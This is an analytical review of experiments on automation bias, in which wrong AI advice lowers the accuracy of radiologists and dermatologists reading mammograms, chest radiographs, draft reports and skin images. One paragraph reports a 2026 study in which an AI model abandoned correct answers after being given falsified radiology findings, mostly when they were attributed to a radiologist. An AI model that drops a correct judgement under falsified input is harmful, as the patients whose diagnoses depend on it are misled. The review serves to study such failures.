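These gaps compare mammograms shown with wrong advice to mammograms shown with correct advice, though they are often quoted as the harm done by wrong advice alone. Dratsch and colleagues describe no unaided reading in their abstract, so the harm from wrong advice cannot be separated from any gain from correct advice. They also don't state in the abstract whether every reader received the wrong suggestions on the same 12 images, which could have been harder or easier than the other 28.

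The harm depends on how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images on their own. Wrong advice lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by about 40 points if they would have been right 60% of the time unaided, and by about 20 points if they would have been right 40% of the time. Assuming that the 12 images were as hard as those with correct advice, and that correct advice did not make anyone worse, this group's unaided accuracy was at most 80% and the harm at most 60 points. Under the same assumptions, the harm to the very experienced group was at most 37 points.

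The inexperienced radiologists agreed with the AI on about 80% of the mammograms where it was right. Where it was wrong, they gave the correct category on about 20%, so they could have agreed with it on up to 80% of those too. There is no baseline, but this is what one would expect from readers who accepted four suggestions in five and could not tell the good ones from the bad. The very experienced radiologists agreed with correct suggestions on 82% of mammograms and with wrong ones on at most 55%, so they could tell the difference at least some of the time.

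"At most" is needed because a reader's wrong rating may differ from the one the AI suggested. The 20% to 45% range is the share of cases that readers got right despite the wrong information, but *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* cites it as the share in which readers followed that information.

Dratsch and colleagues separately measured how far readers moved towards suggestions that were too high. The average bias index was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, so the differences between experience levels are less certain than the finding that all three groups did much worse when the advice was wrong.

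A newer experiment did collect unaided readings. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and then with AI and heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted 30% of a real model's suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but not absurd.

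Six radiologists each received 60 altered suggestions per session, for a total of 360 readings. In half of these, the radiologist saw the suggestion before answering, and followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In the other half, the radiologist answered before seeing the suggestion, and then changed a correct answer to match the AI in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

Committing to an answer therefore seems to have given these radiologists little protection. But the two percentages measure slightly different things, and neither measures harm. The first includes cases in which the reader would have chosen the same wrong category without advice, while the second counts only answers that were initially right. If anything, this makes the second figure more worrying.

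The differences by experience are small in absolute terms. AuntMinnieEurope reports rates of 41.7% for the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the most experienced when the advice came first. Each group had two radiologists, so these rates correspond to 25 and 18 of 60 readings.

### Cancers that a current product missed

Two experiments have used the real mistakes of a commercial system instead of invented ones. Both tested Lunit software that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. In both, the same readers interpreted the same images twice, first without AI and then with it six weeks later.

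For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They chose 60 cases to include many AI errors. The AI had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms for 14 healthy women. It had correctly marked another 26 cancers and cleared six healthy women.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of the cancers alone and only five or six with the software. This is a drop of 32 percentage points, or a loss of 45% of the cancers that readers would otherwise have found. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports sensitivity as "32 percent" higher without AI, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

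The fall seems to have been consistent across readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002, the smallest that an exact version of the researchers' test can produce with ten readers. In that version, it would mean that every reader found fewer of these cancers with AI. But the test compares readers on a fixed set of images, so it doesn't show that the fall would occur with other cancers. If the harm varied between images as much as in the earlier worked example, the margin of error with 14 images and ten readers would be about 20 points either way.

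By contrast, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* included 379 cancers but only three radiologists, so its accuracy figures describe a small team. Two of the radiologists shared the first reading, the third did the second reading, and a pair discussed every examination that either reader had flagged. With AI, specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%.

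The six-point fall in sensitivity is compatible with the larger effect that Taib and colleagues found, because it covers all the cancers, including the 261 that the AI flagged. With AI, the team found 16 cancers that it had missed without AI, but missed 39 that it had found. If all 39 losses and none of the 16 gains were among the 118 cancers that the AI did not flag, sensitivity on those cancers would have fallen by 33 points. This is the largest possible fall, and the true figure could be much smaller.

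The two studies define a miss differently, however. Both displayed marks with a score of 10 or more, but the Swedish researchers who ran the larger study classed an examination as positive only if its highest score reached 40. A cancer with a score of 30 would count as missed in their study even though the radiologist could see a mark on it. Under Taib and colleagues' rule for displaying prompts, the same mark would count as a warning.

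In the Swedish data, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative across the two reading positions, and only six from negative to positive. Random changes of mind between sessions would not be so lopsided. Of the 168 readings changed to negative, 111 were of healthy women and 57 were of women with cancer.

Radiologists were much more likely to drop a suspicion if the evidence had seemed weak without AI. They switched to negative in 30% of readings in one position and 48% in the other for findings they had first put in category 3, on a scale similar to BI-RADS. The figures were 3% and 10% for category 4, and 1% and zero for category 5. Radiologists dropped calcifications, which are bright specks of calcium, less readily than architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the surrounding tissue. They also kept a suspicion more often if they had seen three or more signs of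 cancer.

The lost cancers tended to be small. The team found 119 invasive cancers up to 15 millimetres, down from 134, and 128 larger ones, also down from 134. This matters because screening is meant to find cancers early. It also fits the results from the older software, where skilled readers lost the harder cancers.

The authors distinguish two effects that people call automation bias. In one, the AI moves readers towards its own balance between missed cancers and false alarms. This system had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, and the team moved towards it on both measures. In the other, readers make more mistakes of every kind because they trust the software too much. A hospital might welcome the first effect if its radiologists were recalling too many healthy women. It could adjust that effect by choosing a different threshold, but this would not correct the second.

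### Why readers dismissed false alarms

Taib and colleagues found that median specificity on the 14 healthy cases with false alarms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although false alarms would be expected to lower it.

Specificity was extremely low to begin with, at 21%. The typical reader had cleared three of the 14 women and wanted to recall the other 11, so evidently these images also looked suspicious to people. Specificity could therefore fall by at most 21 points but could rise by up to 79.

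The displayed scores may have helped readers recall fewer healthy cases. In one healthy case that AuntMinnie describes, the software placed three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. The researchers would count the 10% mark as a false alarm, but a reader who was already worried about that spot may well have found the low score reassuring.

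Taken literally, a 35% chance of cancer would be alarming, because BI-RADS recommends a biopsy for anything above 2%. But the Swedish researchers had set their threshold at 40 to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist, so they would have counted the same healthy woman as a correct all-clear. Whether her case shows readers resisting wrong advice or accepting good advice therefore depends on the threshold used to separate a warning from reassurance.

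The order of the sessions could also explain these results, because all ten readers worked without AI first. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second session, specificity on the false alarms would have risen and sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen, whatever the AI showed. Such reluctance would also have lowered sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers, so that result could help separate the explanations.

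Even with AI, the readers wanted to recall most of these healthy women, so Hall is too generous in taking the result as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of AI warnings. Hall also assumes that the readers saw the marks as warnings.

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms anyway, but to avoid adding more marks. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering a given model's threshold will catch more cancers but also put more marks on healthy tissue, so catching more cancers without adding marks requires a more accurate model.

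### Where readers looked

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes, which bears on whether people search less or dismiss what they see. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. These figures come from the paper's abstract. AuntMinnie instead reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, and Hall gives their length as 54 and 56 seconds.

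In comments that Hall quotes, the authors interpret the first result as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. The change is consistent with that but tiny, at 11 fixations instead of about 12 over 25 seconds, while the typical reader lost four or five cancers out of 14. One fewer fixation could matter if it would have landed on the tumour. An average over the whole image cannot show whether that happened, or whether a reader looked straight at the tumour and then dismissed it.

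The time readers spent looking at the tumour itself would be a more telling measure. The AI had cut their search short if they never looked at the tumour, but had changed their interpretation if they looked at it for as long as before and still cleared the woman. Researchers have made this kind of measurement in an experiment on overall accuracy, and RSNA reports that radiologists spent longer on regions containing real lesions when they had AI support.

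Hall quotes the authors as finding that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which does support a link between the advice and the way people searched. If readers had merely been bored or more practised in the second session, their gaze should have changed on the other images too. The comparison is weak for healthy women, because the AI correctly cleared only six, but it also correctly marked 26 cancers.

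With AI, the Swedish radiologists' average time for the two readings of an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds, not counting time spent describing findings. Practice may account for part of the change, since they too did the AI session second. The times also don't show whether readers saved time on obviously healthy images or stopped looking too soon.

### Comparing the results by type of error

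Across the experiments, the changes under wrong advice ranged from a fall of 60 points to a rise of 18. Differences in the type of error and in the comparison used explain much of this variation.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | No marks on 9 cancers | Other readers without software | Sensitivity 46% to 21% |
| Taib and colleagues | 14 missed cancers | Same readers and images, unaided | Sensitivity 71% to 39% |
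| *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* | 118 missed cancers, 15 false alarms | Same team and images, unaided, with all cancers pooled | Sensitivity 81% to 75% |
| Taib and colleagues | 14 false alarms | Same readers and images, unaided | Specificity 21% to 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 wrong categories | Images with correct advice | Correct ratings 80–82% to 20–46% |
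| Pesapane and colleagues | 60 categories off by one | None: share of wrong advice followed | 36% followed |

For missed cancers, the evidence is fairly consistent. Two experiments more than 20 years apart, with very different software, measured falls of 25 and 32 points, and in both the readers lost roughly half of the cancers they would have found alone. Both used few images and an unusually high rate of software misses. In Taib and colleagues' set, 14 of the 20 cases the AI treated as negative had cancer. In ordinary screening, an all-clear from a good system is almost always right, so trusting it would normally serve readers well.

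That habit becomes dangerous if the software changes. In an editorial on the experiment that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook a drop in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. The readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues were in a similar position. They had learned to trust the program on one set of cases, then read another set in which it missed two-thirds of the cancers. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

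The evidence on false alarms conflicts. In the German experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists readily moved towards categories that were too high, while British screening readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI marked them. The British readers were more experienced than many of the German participants, and they saw a mark with a number instead of a suggested category. They also already found the images suspicious. Researchers could test which of these differences matters by taking healthy mammograms that readers usually clear on their own and showing the same false alarm as a category 4 suggestion, a high-scoring mark or a low-scoring one.

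## Chest radiographs: what happened when the advice was wrong

Two experiments supply most of the evidence on wrong advice for chest radiographs. One had 265 physicians but did not collect unaided readings, while the other did but included only five radiologists in its analysis.

### Eight cases and 265 physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States or Canada. Each participant reviewed eight cases online, each with a chest radiograph, a short clinical history and advice that listed findings and a primary diagnosis. The advice was inaccurate for two of the eight cases, chosen at random for each participant. Invented findings supported each wrong diagnosis, and six other radiologists helped check that the advice was plausible.

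Human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers told about half the participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They said both sources performed on par with experts.

| Physicians | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | about 90% | 50% | 40.1 points |
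| Internal and emergency physicians | about 75% | 38% | 37.5 points |

Gaube and colleagues write that radiologists did "40.10% better" with accurate advice, which could mean either a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points. The results for individual physicians show that it is a difference in percentage points. Of the 138 radiologists, 39 rejected both wrong suggestions, 61 rejected one and 38 rejected neither, so they gave 139 correct answers out of 276, or 50%, with wrong advice. If it were a 40% relative improvement, they would have been right only 71% of the time with accurate advice, which is too low for a group in which just four people scored 50% or less overall.

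Participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and, if they disagreed, gave another one. When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement as a correct answer, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. The accuracy figures of 50% and 38% are therefore upper limits on how often physicians given wrong advice named the right disease.

The experiment deliberately had no unaided arm. The researchers argued that physicians already get advice from colleagues, so human advice was a natural comparison for AI advice, and that checking a suggestion is a different task from producing a diagnosis. This design suits a study of the source of advice, but it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. If radiologists working alone would have been right half the time, the wrong advice did no harm. As with the mammograms, the harm was at most the gap in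 accuracy between correct and wrong advice, provided that correct advice did not make anyone worse.

Differences in difficulty between images cannot explain these gaps, because each radiograph carried correct advice for some participants and wrong advice for others.

Accuracy under wrong advice varies widely between experiments. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes one in which it was 24% to 26%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers another in which it was about 62% with systematically biased models.

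### Whether the AI label mattered

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The rating combined agreement with the findings, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the same source again. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by label. Radiologists still followed the advice labeled as AI, and the label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group.

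Gaube and colleagues offer several explanations. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or radiologists may have given the opinion they thought they should hold. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that radiologists who complain about a product will catch its mistakes.

The label had no significant effect on accuracy, but the regression estimate for radiologists does not rule out that one label more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. The experiment also tested only the name of the source, since both descriptions gave the same expert-level performance. Radiologists might behave differently if they believed that a particular AI was much better or worse than a colleague.

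The radiologists' low opinion of AI advice may not last. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in a later experiment, both radiologists and other physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) examines the same question in AI models instead of physicians. The models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images and then received a false finding, either as the output of a software tool or as a statement attributed to a radiologist. One model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool output and in 10 of 13 after the radiologist's statement. The two messages differed in format, and the models saw the tool's output only if they asked for it, so the label may not have caused the difference.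 Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by showing identical text under both labels.

### What two wrong cases can reveal about one physician

Gaube and colleagues also classified individual physicians, each of whom saw two pieces of wrong advice. They called physicians susceptible if they were wrong both times (27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians) and critical if they rejected the advice both times (28.3% of radiologists and 17.3% of the others). With only two cases per person, these figures are weak evidence that some doctors are gullible and others are resistant.

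If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting any wrong suggestion, about a quarter would still, by chance, reject neither of two wrong suggestions, and another quarter would reject both. The table compares the actual numbers with those expected if all physicians in a group were equally susceptible.

| Group | Wrong both times | Right once | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, actual | 38 | 61 | 39 |
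| Radiologists, expected | 34 | 69 | 35 |
| Other physicians, actual | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Other physicians, expected | 49 | 60 | 18 |

Each label applies to only about four more people than chance would produce, and a chi-square test does not rule out that the members of either group were all equally susceptible. Physicians may well differ in how easily wrong advice misleads them, but two cases per physician are too few to show it. Chance could also explain why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, such as attitude towards AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

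Chance in the choice of cases also affected which physicians were labeled susceptible. A physician who got wrong advice on two difficult radiographs was more likely to be labeled this way than one who got wrong advice on two easy ones.

The researchers point out that many susceptible physicians had fairly high overall accuracy. The scoring partly explains this, since anyone who accepted all eight suggestions without looking at the images would score 75% and also count as susceptible.

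The percentages therefore fairly describe what happened in the experiment, but a hospital should not use a test like this to decide which doctors need extra training. With ten wrong suggestions per person, a physician with an even chance of rejecting each one would accept all ten only about once in a thousand tests, so accepting all ten would be much stronger evidence that a physician is susceptible to wrong advice.

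### Cases with the widest gaps

Physicians were less accurate on all eight radiographs when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, but the size of the difference varied. They did fairly well on one case whichever advice they received. They did poorly on another with either kind of advice, possibly because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule.

The researchers had chosen two cases to exploit known blind spots, and the gaps were large in both. Readers often overlook disease behind the heart, where the heart's shadow hides it, and at the tops of the lungs, where the ribs and collarbones overlap. A physician who does not routinely check these areas has little chance of finding the evidence against a wrong diagnosis, but learns what to look for from correct advice.

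Gaube and colleagues think that participants could have avoided some mistakes by using the image viewer's magnifier and contrast settings. These tools should have revealed a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), a small collapse at the top of a lung and a broken rib. But the viewer was separate from the survey page, and the researchers had told participants that the experiment would take 10 to 15 minutes. That left less than two minutes to review each case and answer six questions about it, so some participants may have relied on the advice because checking it took too long.

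### Five radiologists, four readings

Bernstein and colleagues did collect unaided readings. Their radiologists read the 90 radiographs in four sessions, each time deciding whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the sham AI's label appeared on each image, and an experimenter also read it aloud over a video call.

The three AI sessions used the same labels under different conditions. In the kept-record condition, the radiologists were told that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In the deleted-record condition, they were told that it would not be saved. The third condition also had a kept record, and added a box around the suspicious area whenever the AI labeled an image abnormal.

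The table gives the error rates on the 12 images for which the AI's advice was wrong, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The missed-cancer rate covers the four images that the AI wrongly labelled normal, and the false-alarm rate covers the eight it wrongly labelled abnormal.

| Condition | Session | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | First | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
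| Record kept, no box | Second or third | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Record deleted, no box | Second or third | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Record kept, box | Fourth | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Compared with unaided reading, false-negative advice lowered sensitivity by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the condition. False-positive advice lowered specificity by 29 to 35 points.

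The order of the sessions can't easily explain both results. If radiologists had only become more or less willing to recommend a scan, one kind of error would have increased and the other decreased, but both increased. Accuracy also rose on the images with correct labels.

The false alarms had the opposite effect from those in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, perhaps because the chest radiologists saw and heard the word "Abnormal" instead of a score that might be low. A box without a score did not reassure them, and they still recommended an unnecessary scan in about 80% of readings. The researchers had also told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, which gave them reason to expect disease.

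### Twenty readings

The percentages look more precise than they are. Five radiologists reading four images produce 20 readings, so each missed cancer adds five percentage points. The published figures aren't multiples of five because they are estimates from a statistical model. The 2.7% figure probably represents no more than one missed cancer, and 33.0% corresponds to six or seven. There were 40 readings of the images with false-positive advice, so each of those readings counts for 2.5 points.

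The confidence intervals are also too narrow to apply to other images. For missed cancers with a kept record and no box, the interval runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. Even twenty independent readings would give a wider interval, from about 17% to 55%, and these readings were not independent. If harm varied between readers and images as much as in the earlier worked example, the margin of error would be about ±39 percentage points for false-negative advice and ±29 for false-positive advice.

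So the experiment is good evidence that wrong labels swayed these radiologists on these images, but it gives only a rough idea of how much they would sway others. The group was also a convenience sample from one site. All six original readers, including the one excluded from the analysis, are authors of the paper, but they learned of the deception only after the last session.

### Records and boxes

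Bernstein and colleagues expected radiologists to follow the AI more often when its result was kept on file, because a lawyer could later find a record of the disagreement. False alarms were more common when the result was kept (86.0%) than when it was deleted (80.5%, p = 0.03). The difference in missed cancers (33.0% compared with 26.7%) was not significant.

The box seemed to reduce missed cancers, from 33.0% without it to 20.7% with it (p = 0.04). The paper's summary says that false alarms also decreased, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.19).

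If the statistical model's estimates are close to the raw shares, both significant results depend on very few readings. The box would account for two or three missed cancers out of 20, and the deleted record for about two false alarms out of 40. A simple paired test, which compares how many answers changed in each direction, could not give a p value below 0.25 for either difference, so the reported significance depends heavily on that model.

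The design also controls for order effects better in one comparison than in the other. Three radiologists did the kept-record condition before the deleted-record condition and two did the reverse, so the effects of practice should largely cancel out. The box condition always came last. By then, the radiologists had viewed the images three times over most of a year and had seen two supposed AI programs make exactly the same mistakes, so they may have become better at the task or more suspicious of the software.

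The box also seems unlikely to have helped directly, because it appeared only when the AI called an image abnormal, so the four cancers the AI missed never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without a box. But readers in mammography studies treated the absence of a mark as reassurance, which suggests the opposite effect. An experiment that put the box condition first for half the readers could test whether the benefit is real.

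A kept record may influence radiologists more in a hospital than it did in the experiment, where they knew that nobody could sue them. Bernstein has since studied the legal risk with mock juries. According to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), jurors considered radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

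These verdicts give radiologists a reason to accept an AI's warning even if they think it is wrong, which is consistent with the extra false alarms they raised when the AI's results were kept on file. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI made mistakes. A hospital that keeps AI results on file could therefore include the product's error rate, although nobody has yet tested whether this would change how radiologists read.

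### Newer experiments with real errors

Recent chest imaging experiments have mostly used mistakes that real AI systems make. In one from the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the chest radiographs of 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that none of the products consistently improved accuracy. With some products, some radiologists became less accurate on nodules and fluid around the lung because they raised more false alarms. Four of the five nevertheless felt more confident with AI, and three read significantly faster.

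The extra false alarms came from products on sale and are consistent with the results of Bernstein and colleagues. But the comparison pools all the images, so it does not show how often a radiologist copied a false alarm from the AI. The sessions were also only 14 days apart, half the minimum the FDA recommends, so the radiologists may have remembered some images.

Large language models can supply an argument along with a diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a Korean experiment that gave ten readers 100 chest cases, including radiographs, CT and other scans. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in 27%.

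The researchers rated the quality of the models' reasoning. Higher ratings were associated with 21% lower odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion, but also with 71% higher odds that a reader would accept a wrong one. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung lining as synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its description of the scan was persuasive, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

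Sánchez reviewed the field and found no direct test of the idea that fluent AI text makes automation bias more likely. The Korean result supports the idea but doesn't settle it, because well-argued mistakes may also be more plausible. A direct test would give all readers the same wrong diagnosis, with a strong argument for some and a weak one for others.

### Draft reports with inserted errors

Language models can also draft the whole radiology report for the radiologist to correct and sign. Wrong advice is then either a sentence the radiologist should delete or a missing finding the radiologist should add.

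The closest experiment to a planted-error study used chest CT scans instead of radiographs. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn the original reports of 20 scans into drafts and insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. A specialist radiologist and two residents each reported all 20 scans, starting some from a draft and the others from a standard template that described a healthy chest. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

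Reports averaged 0.27 errors with drafts (eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with templates (11 in 29), but the difference was not significant. The median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, though one reader's average rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. The paper cites Yu and colleagues (2024) on how differently AI affects individual radiologists.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can save time without compromising accuracy, even when some contain errors. Their experiment is too small to support the claim about accuracy. Only about 15 of the signed reports started from a draft with inserted errors, and they do not report how many of those errors remained in the signed version. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

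The comparison with a template is also hard to interpret. A template that describes a healthy chest is wrong for any patient with disease, so readers in both conditions had to correct the text, but they knew the template was not an opinion about the patient. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. This made invented findings easier to notice than omitted ones, which left only an ordinary sentence about healthy tissue. A larger study should report invented and omitted findings separately.

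Radiologists who know they are looking for errors seem to find many of them. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked chest and abdominal reports containing up to seven inserted errors, without knowing how many each report had. They noted an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two inserted errors, 4.2 in reports with five to seven, and almost none in reports without any. This was a proofreading task, so it doesn't measure how many errors the same radiologists would notice while trying to finish a day's reports.

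In *RadMatch*, the researchers intended every inserted error to matter clinically, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. Counting all inserted errors equally could therefore underrate careful readers, who may ignore a mistake that would not affect the patient. In future studies, radiologists who are not readers should grade the clinical significance of each error beforehand.

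The planted errors should also resemble those in real drafts, including omissions as well as invented findings. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found invented findings in 0.3% of reports from the best of five models and 17.4% from the worst. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises another set of results, in which omissions were a larger problem. Reviewers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' own reports.

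Experiments with real drafts of chest radiograph reports have so far concentrated on speed and overall quality. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a study in which five radiologists read 758 radiographs an average of 14 seconds faster with drafts, and their sensitivity improved for some findings. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes another study with five radiologists, who approved a larger share of drafts without changes as the study went on.

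The researchers interpret that rise as growing confidence in the AI. The rise could be harmless if the radiologists had learned that most drafts were good enough to sign, or dangerous if they had stopped checking. Researchers could find out which by planting a few errors early in such a study and a few comparable ones near the end. Radiologists who had stopped checking would sign more of the later errors.

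## Skin images: what happened when the advice was wrong

In the main experiments on skin images, readers gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion, so the fall in accuracy after wrong advice can be calculated. The design also shows how often readers abandoned a right answer. Papers on skin images often report this switching rate instead of the fall in accuracy, although the two figures can differ widely.

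### A wrong diagnosis chosen at random

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited readers through DermaChallenge, a website that turns skin cancer diagnosis into a game. Readers stated their experience with a dermatoscope and took short tests to check it. For each dermatoscopic image of a pigmented spot, they then chose one of seven diagnoses, three malignant (including melanoma) and four benign (including ordinary moles).

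The first experiment used only genuine advice and compared ways of presenting it. Its 302 readers, including 169 dermatologists, worked through rounds of 28 images. They diagnosed each image first unaided and then with one of four kinds of support.

| Support | What the reader saw | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, seven probabilities | A probability for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
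| AI, one probability | The chance that the spot was malignant | No improvement |
| AI, similar images | Images with known diagnoses | No improvement |
| Human ratings | How often earlier human readers chose each diagnosis | Rose |

A single probability of malignancy is little help in choosing among three malignant diagnoses, but it might be more useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images and 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as they went on.

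In the second experiment, with 155 readers, the researchers kept only the seven probabilities. For some images that the AI had diagnosed correctly, they switched the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Each round contained two of these images, seven with unaltered advice and eight that patients had taken of their own skin.

Readers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with unaltered advice and fell by a median of 6.3 points with altered advice. In their blog post *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler call it "a bit scary" that readers did worse with the faulty AI than they had alone.

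The 9.5-point rise probably understates the gain from correct advice, because some of the unaltered advice was wrong too. The AI's accuracy on the test images, averaged across the seven diagnoses, was about 78%.

The 6.3-point fall is much smaller than most of the falls for missed cancers on mammograms and chest radiographs. A diagnosis picked at random may be absurd and so easy to reject. But switching the numbers presumably gave the wrong diagnosis the high probability that the AI had assigned to the right one. In the first experiment, readers changed their answers more often when the AI gave its own diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. Real networks tend to assign lower probabilities to their chosen diagnosis when they are wrong, which may warn readers of a genuine error in a way that the switched numbers did not.

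In the first experiment, the least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 14.7% for the experts. The researchers treated a quick answer as a sign of confidence. The experts' accuracy rose by 13.4 points on images where they had been unsure, but fell by only 0.7 points on images where they had been confident.

Tschandl and colleagues found that readers in all five experience groups were liable to do worse with altered AI advice than they had done alone. They plot the groups separately but state the median only for all readers together, and only 14 readers had more than ten years' experience. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts than it is for any estimate of how much less accuracy they lose than other readers.

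The authors suggest that readers who build up enough trust to benefit from an AI also become vulnerable when it fails. However, they did not measure trust, and they describe no opening phase of correct advice like the one Dratsch and colleagues used for mammograms. Altered and unaltered advice appeared in the same rounds.

### Switching rates and falls in accuracy

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) studied a real network's errors in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*. Twelve dermatologists from nine German university hospitals each classified 100 dermatoscopic images, half melanomas and half moles. No two dermatologists had the same images. They first worked alone, and in later surveys they saw the AI's answer, its confidence and their own earlier answer. The researchers told them beforehand how many melanomas to expect and that the AI was about 80% accurate.

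With the AI, the dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. In cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, they changed to the wrong answer 39% of the time. That percentage covers only those cases, not all images, and doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 39 points. The table converts the results into rounded averages per 100 images.

| AI's advice | Dermatologist's unaided answer | Images | Answers changed |
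|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 27 | 12 |
| Correct | Right | 55 | 0 |

The AI was wrong on 18 images. The dermatologists were right on ten of these without the AI and on six with it, so their accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points, from 56% to 33%. The 39% is calculated only from the ten images they got right without the AI. The four correct answers they lost amount to 4% of all images.

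On the 82 images with correct advice, right answers rose from 55 to 67, a gain of about 15 points.

In general, the relationship is

harm = (*p* × *s*) − ((1 − *p*) × *c*)

where *p* is unaided accuracy on the images with wrong advice, *s* is the share of right answers that readers abandon for wrong ones, and *c* is the share of wrong answers that they correct. Here *c* was almost zero. With only two possible answers, a dermatologist who was wrong about an image agreed with the wrong advice and had no reason to reconsider.

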